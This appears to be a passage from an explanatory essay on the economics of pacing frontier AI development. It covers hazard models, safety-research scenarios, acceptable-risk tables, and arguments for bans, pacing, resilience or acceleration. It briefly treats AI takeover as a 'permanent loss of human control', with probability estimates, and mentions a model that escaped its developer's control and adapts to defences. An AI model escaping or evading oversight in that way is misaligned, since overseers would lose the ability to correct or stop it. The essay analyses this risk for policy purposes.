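The rules now in force are probably worth their cost, because even a tiny fall in the chance of a large disaster would justify them. If five companies each spent $182 million a year on compliance, the higher estimate for a large developer, the total would be $910 million a year. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) takes $10 million per life as a typical value for the United States, which puts the loss from a disaster that killed a million people at $10 trillion. The rules would therefore break even if they cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by about one in 11,000. They would be much harder to justify if they prevented only smaller disasters, since 50 deaths would be valued at $500 million, less than one year of compliance.

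Slowing development could lower the risk much more, but it would also postpone what AI might do for medicine, science and incomes. On economists' usual assumptions, cutting extinction risk by about one percentage point, or even less, would justify a year's delay. Whether a delay would cut the risk that much depends on how quickly safety research makes models safer, which nobody has measured.

### What a delay would postpone

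Amodei trained as a biologist and went into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the fastest way to find new treatments for disease. Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year and halves the death rate. If that AI arrived a year late, incomes would be about 7% lower in every later year, and roughly 40 million people worldwide would die earlier than they otherwise would have.

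These are generous assumptions, and limits on frontier research would postpone only the benefits that need better models. Fist and Khan of IFP argue that chips and staff moved out of automated AI research could help other industries use existing models. They think this could spread the benefits more widely than if companies concentrated on internal research.

### Danger per month and danger per step

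Economists describe an ongoing risk by its hazard, the chance per month that a disaster happens if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of disaster in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

AI creates two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a dangerous model in the world and builds up for as long as the model is there. Step risk comes from training a stronger model whose behavior nobody knows yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction in a 2014 book, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

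Slower development does not by itself change the risk from each upgrade (step risk), but it adds to the risk that builds up over time (state risk). Suppose a developer plans ten upgrades, each adding 0.01 of hazard, and its models add another 0.005 every month. At one upgrade a month, the total hazard is 0.15, a 14% chance of disaster. At one upgrade every two months, it is 0.20, or 18%. The slower schedule is safer only if the extra ten months of safety research cut the total hazard by more than a quarter.

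Gan puts these pieces into one equation:

*hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)*

Here *h* is the state risk of the current model and *k* is the step risk of each unit of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Knowledge gained today lowers the hazard from every later model, so in this equation early safety research is worth more than the same work done later.

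### A monthly limit on risk

Gan applies the equation to the same 18-month scenario he used for the pace of research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. At full speed, it has a 75% chance of happening, and three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

The 75% figure is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% to 10%.

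The assumed productivity of safety research is also a judgment. The AI Futures Project thought a system of outside risk assessments could cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that each month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger.

In the first scenario, a regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month across three companies and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, because a rival might catch up in about a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous for the hazard limit, so safety research has to halve its danger almost six times. That would take 17.2 months with every chip doing safety work, and the regulator has 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and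 no rule could meet both limits.

Gan proposes that a developer spend 12 months only on safety research, then follow its original development path a year late. Because the developer has more chips by then, this path takes only an eighth of its compute, and the rest goes to safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

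Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. All of that loss would come early, because they would get no services for the first 30 months, and a government would struggle to defend that. A regulator who was sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes could choose a plan with 7.5 months of safety research at the start. That plan would also leave an 8% risk, but customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services.

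A monthly limit guarantees less safety than these results suggest. If the hazard stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The risk in the scenario is 8% only because the hazard is far below the limit until near the end.

If safety research achieved nothing, most ways of slowing down would raise the chance of catastrophe. Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares, with 25% for safety and 7.7% for capability research, would raise it by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because developers would spend longer at the most dangerous levels. But a 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, since the developer would return with more chips and get through the dangerous stage faster. A pause starting in about month 13 or later would raise the risk.

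Early pauses look best partly because Gan assumes that safety research on today's models works equally well for later ones. If stronger models tripled the productivity of safety research and older findings lost half their value over the same period, the best time to start a one-year pause would be about month 9.

### Who should give up the compute?

Extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's second paper first covers the case where it comes from customers and capability research continues at full speed. In that case, raising safety research's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% for the whole 18 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

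Doing more of the safety work early improves this result without adding to customers' losses. If more than a third of compute goes to safety at first and the share then falls back to 5%, the chance drops to 51%. Early findings protect more models, and customers lose less when models are still weak and chips scarce. In a version that starts from a 25% chance, the same approach cuts it to 14%. In both versions, customers lose about 0.4% of five years of services and no model is delayed.

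| Plan | Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year services | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None | None |
| More safety work, paid for by customers | 100% | 51% | 0.4% | None |
| 7.5 months of safety research first | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | 7.5 months |
| 12 months of safety research first | 69% | 8% | 13% | 12 months |
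| 12 months of safety research first | 100% | 2% | 13% | 12 months |

Taking the compute from capability research instead would cut about 25% more hazard, because slower progress gives safety research more time to work. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would release when it finished.

Whether it is cheaper to take compute from capability research or from customers depends on the share of its compute a developer spends on that research. In Gan's baseline the share is 50%, and taking compute from customers is cheaper if they could use the chips released at the end. Above 64%, taking it from capability research is always cheaper, because a developer with that much research compute loses little time by giving up some of it. Anthropic may be above 64%, since 73% of its compute spending did not serve paying customers. If so, a rule should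 take the compute from its research. But the 73% includes more than capability research, so the true share could be below 64%.

A regulator could choose the split without first measuring how well safety research works. Gan tested 13 versions of the technology, and in ten of them a fixed split chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best fixed split for that version. In the other three, safety work also made models more capable, and not knowing this widened the gap. How well safety research works matters much more for how much danger the extra compute removes, and so for whether a delay is worthwhile.

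### How much risk is worth taking?

Jones considered when a dangerous AI is worth using. In his model, the AI either kills everyone at the start or brings much faster growth. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a risk-aversion coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same benefit. At 2 or 3, the benefit levels off, so even unlimited wealth is only somewhat better than a comfortable life.

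The table gives the highest one-time extinction risk worth taking for 10% growth in Jones's model. The last column uses the same model to show how many percentage points of risk a one-year delay would have to remove to be worth it. Jones did not make this calculation.

| Risk aversion | Effect of AI on death rates | Highest risk worth taking | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
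| About 1 | None | 35% | 0.7 points |
| 2 | None | 4.9% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | None | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| About 1 | Halved | 57% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | Halved | 29% | 0.6 points |
| 3 | Halved | 26.5% | 0.6 points |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction so much because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction, and they don't lose value the way extra income does. Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With risk aversion of 2 and an AI that brings unlimited wealth, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If the AI halves death rates, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

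The third column ranges from 1.9% to 57%, so reasonable people can disagree completely about whether to build such an AI. They should disagree much less about a delay, because the last column never goes far above one percentage point. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, the extra safety work would have to remove between 2% and 22% of that risk to justify a year's delay. Under Gan's assumption, a year would remove about 63%. Safety research could therefore be much less productive than Gan assumes and still justify the wait, provided a less careful rival didn't use the year to take the lead.

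Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. In his simplest model, launching it raises the life expectancy of people alive today even if the chance that it kills them all is as high as 97%. A 3% chance of living another 1,400 years averages out at 42 years, about what a middle-aged person can expect anyway.

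That model compares launching with never launching, so it does not address whether to launch this year or next. Bostrom's fuller models often favor moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full use, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He considers only people alive today, but in a forum version of the paper he stresses that other factors matter too, and in a reply to critics he says he would not endorse this narrow focus as his overall view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still objected, in *Full speed ahead*, that Bostrom was arguing for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

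### How fast should a risky technology advance?

Some argue that faster development can be safer because dangerous technologies already exist, so standing still is not safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that progress can lower total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making society richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

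Their argument has an important limit, described in a passage quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. If danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, faster growth adds to step risk. Making ten upgrades in a month might well be more dangerous than making them over a year, because testers would have no time to learn from one before the next.

The 2024 version of the paper also concerned acceleration across all sectors at once. Its result therefore has little bearing on pacing, which would slow capability research while speeding up safety research. The result does count against a general slowdown that also cut safety work.

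Economists who study how society learns about a new technology tend to recommend starting slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual at first and speed up as people learn about the risks. According to the published version, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Companies move too fast in this model because they do not bear all the harm they cause.

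In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a regulator should do when the company knows more than the regulator does. Society learns about a technology by using more of it, which is hard to undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company can scale up in each period that changes as the regulator learns. For example, a regulator might plan to let a company double its scale every six months but leave the cap unchanged after a bad test result.

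The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the project itself. A company that privately knows its technology is dangerous may go slower than the cap, which only helps, and a company that is too eager can't go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best worst-case result whatever the company knows, as long as it is at least as keen on the technology as society is. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep as circumstances change.

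The proof doesn't establish how fast the limit should be, but it suggests that a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days is crude, and that the power to extend it, which Amodei also proposes, is valuable despite the uncertainty it creates for developers. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by announcing in advance which test results would lead to an extension.

### The positions in the public debate

Supporters of a ban can point out that nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Jones's table also gives a ban some support. For people with risk aversion of 2 or 3 who don't expect AI to lengthen lives, even 10% growth would not justify a 5% chance of extinction.

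The main objection to a ban in one country is that others would get ahead, which is partly why Amodei rejects a full pause. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, since his fear of falling behind would not apply. A permanent ban would also give up any gains in life expectancy from AI, which are the reason for most of the risk that is acceptable in Jones's more cautious cases.

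The best argument for pacing AI development is that competition can push companies into a race that none of them should want. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies choosing between speed and safety, and find that when the market is large enough, companies race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. A rule that binds all companies can improve the outcome in some cases, and it would keep most of the benefits that a ban would give up.

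Slower development improves safety only if companies use the extra time well, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether they do. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write a reporting rule that a determined company couldn't game. He adds that embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised them.

Fist and Khan's threshold plan would cause little delay if the fears turned out to be exaggerated, because nobody would have to slow down until automated research became dangerous. They worry that without preparation, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers, which would also take chips away from useful applications. But their plan depends on officials spotting the danger early enough to act, and progress might be very fast by then.

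**Resilience without a slowdown.** Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations adapt, which will be slower. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience has the major advantage of also protecting against models that domestic rules can't reach, including foreign ones whose weights anyone can download.

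Resilience works better against some dangers than others. Fist and Khan note that defenders can use new models to find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same models. They doubt this would work for engineered viruses, because AI can already design working viral genomes and society may not be able to produce protective equipment in time. Resilience would also be less effective against a model that had escaped its developer's control and could adapt to new defenses. Spending on resilience makes sense under every position here, but it can replace a slowdown only for dangers that defenders can keep up with.

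In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, please!, James Pethokoukis argues against new rules and concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". He relies on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and on the older idea that rich, inventive societies cope best with unforeseen dangers.

That model's "richer is safer" effect works only if society spends its new wealth on safety, and rules are one way to make that happen, which weakens the model as an argument against all regulation. Pethokoukis accepts targeted regulation, and he notes that Aschenbrenner has called for much tighter security at AI companies and a formal partnership with the government. Pethokoukis's argument counts against long pauses and permanent bans, but it has little force against safety plans and audits, which probably slow the largest developers by less than 1%.
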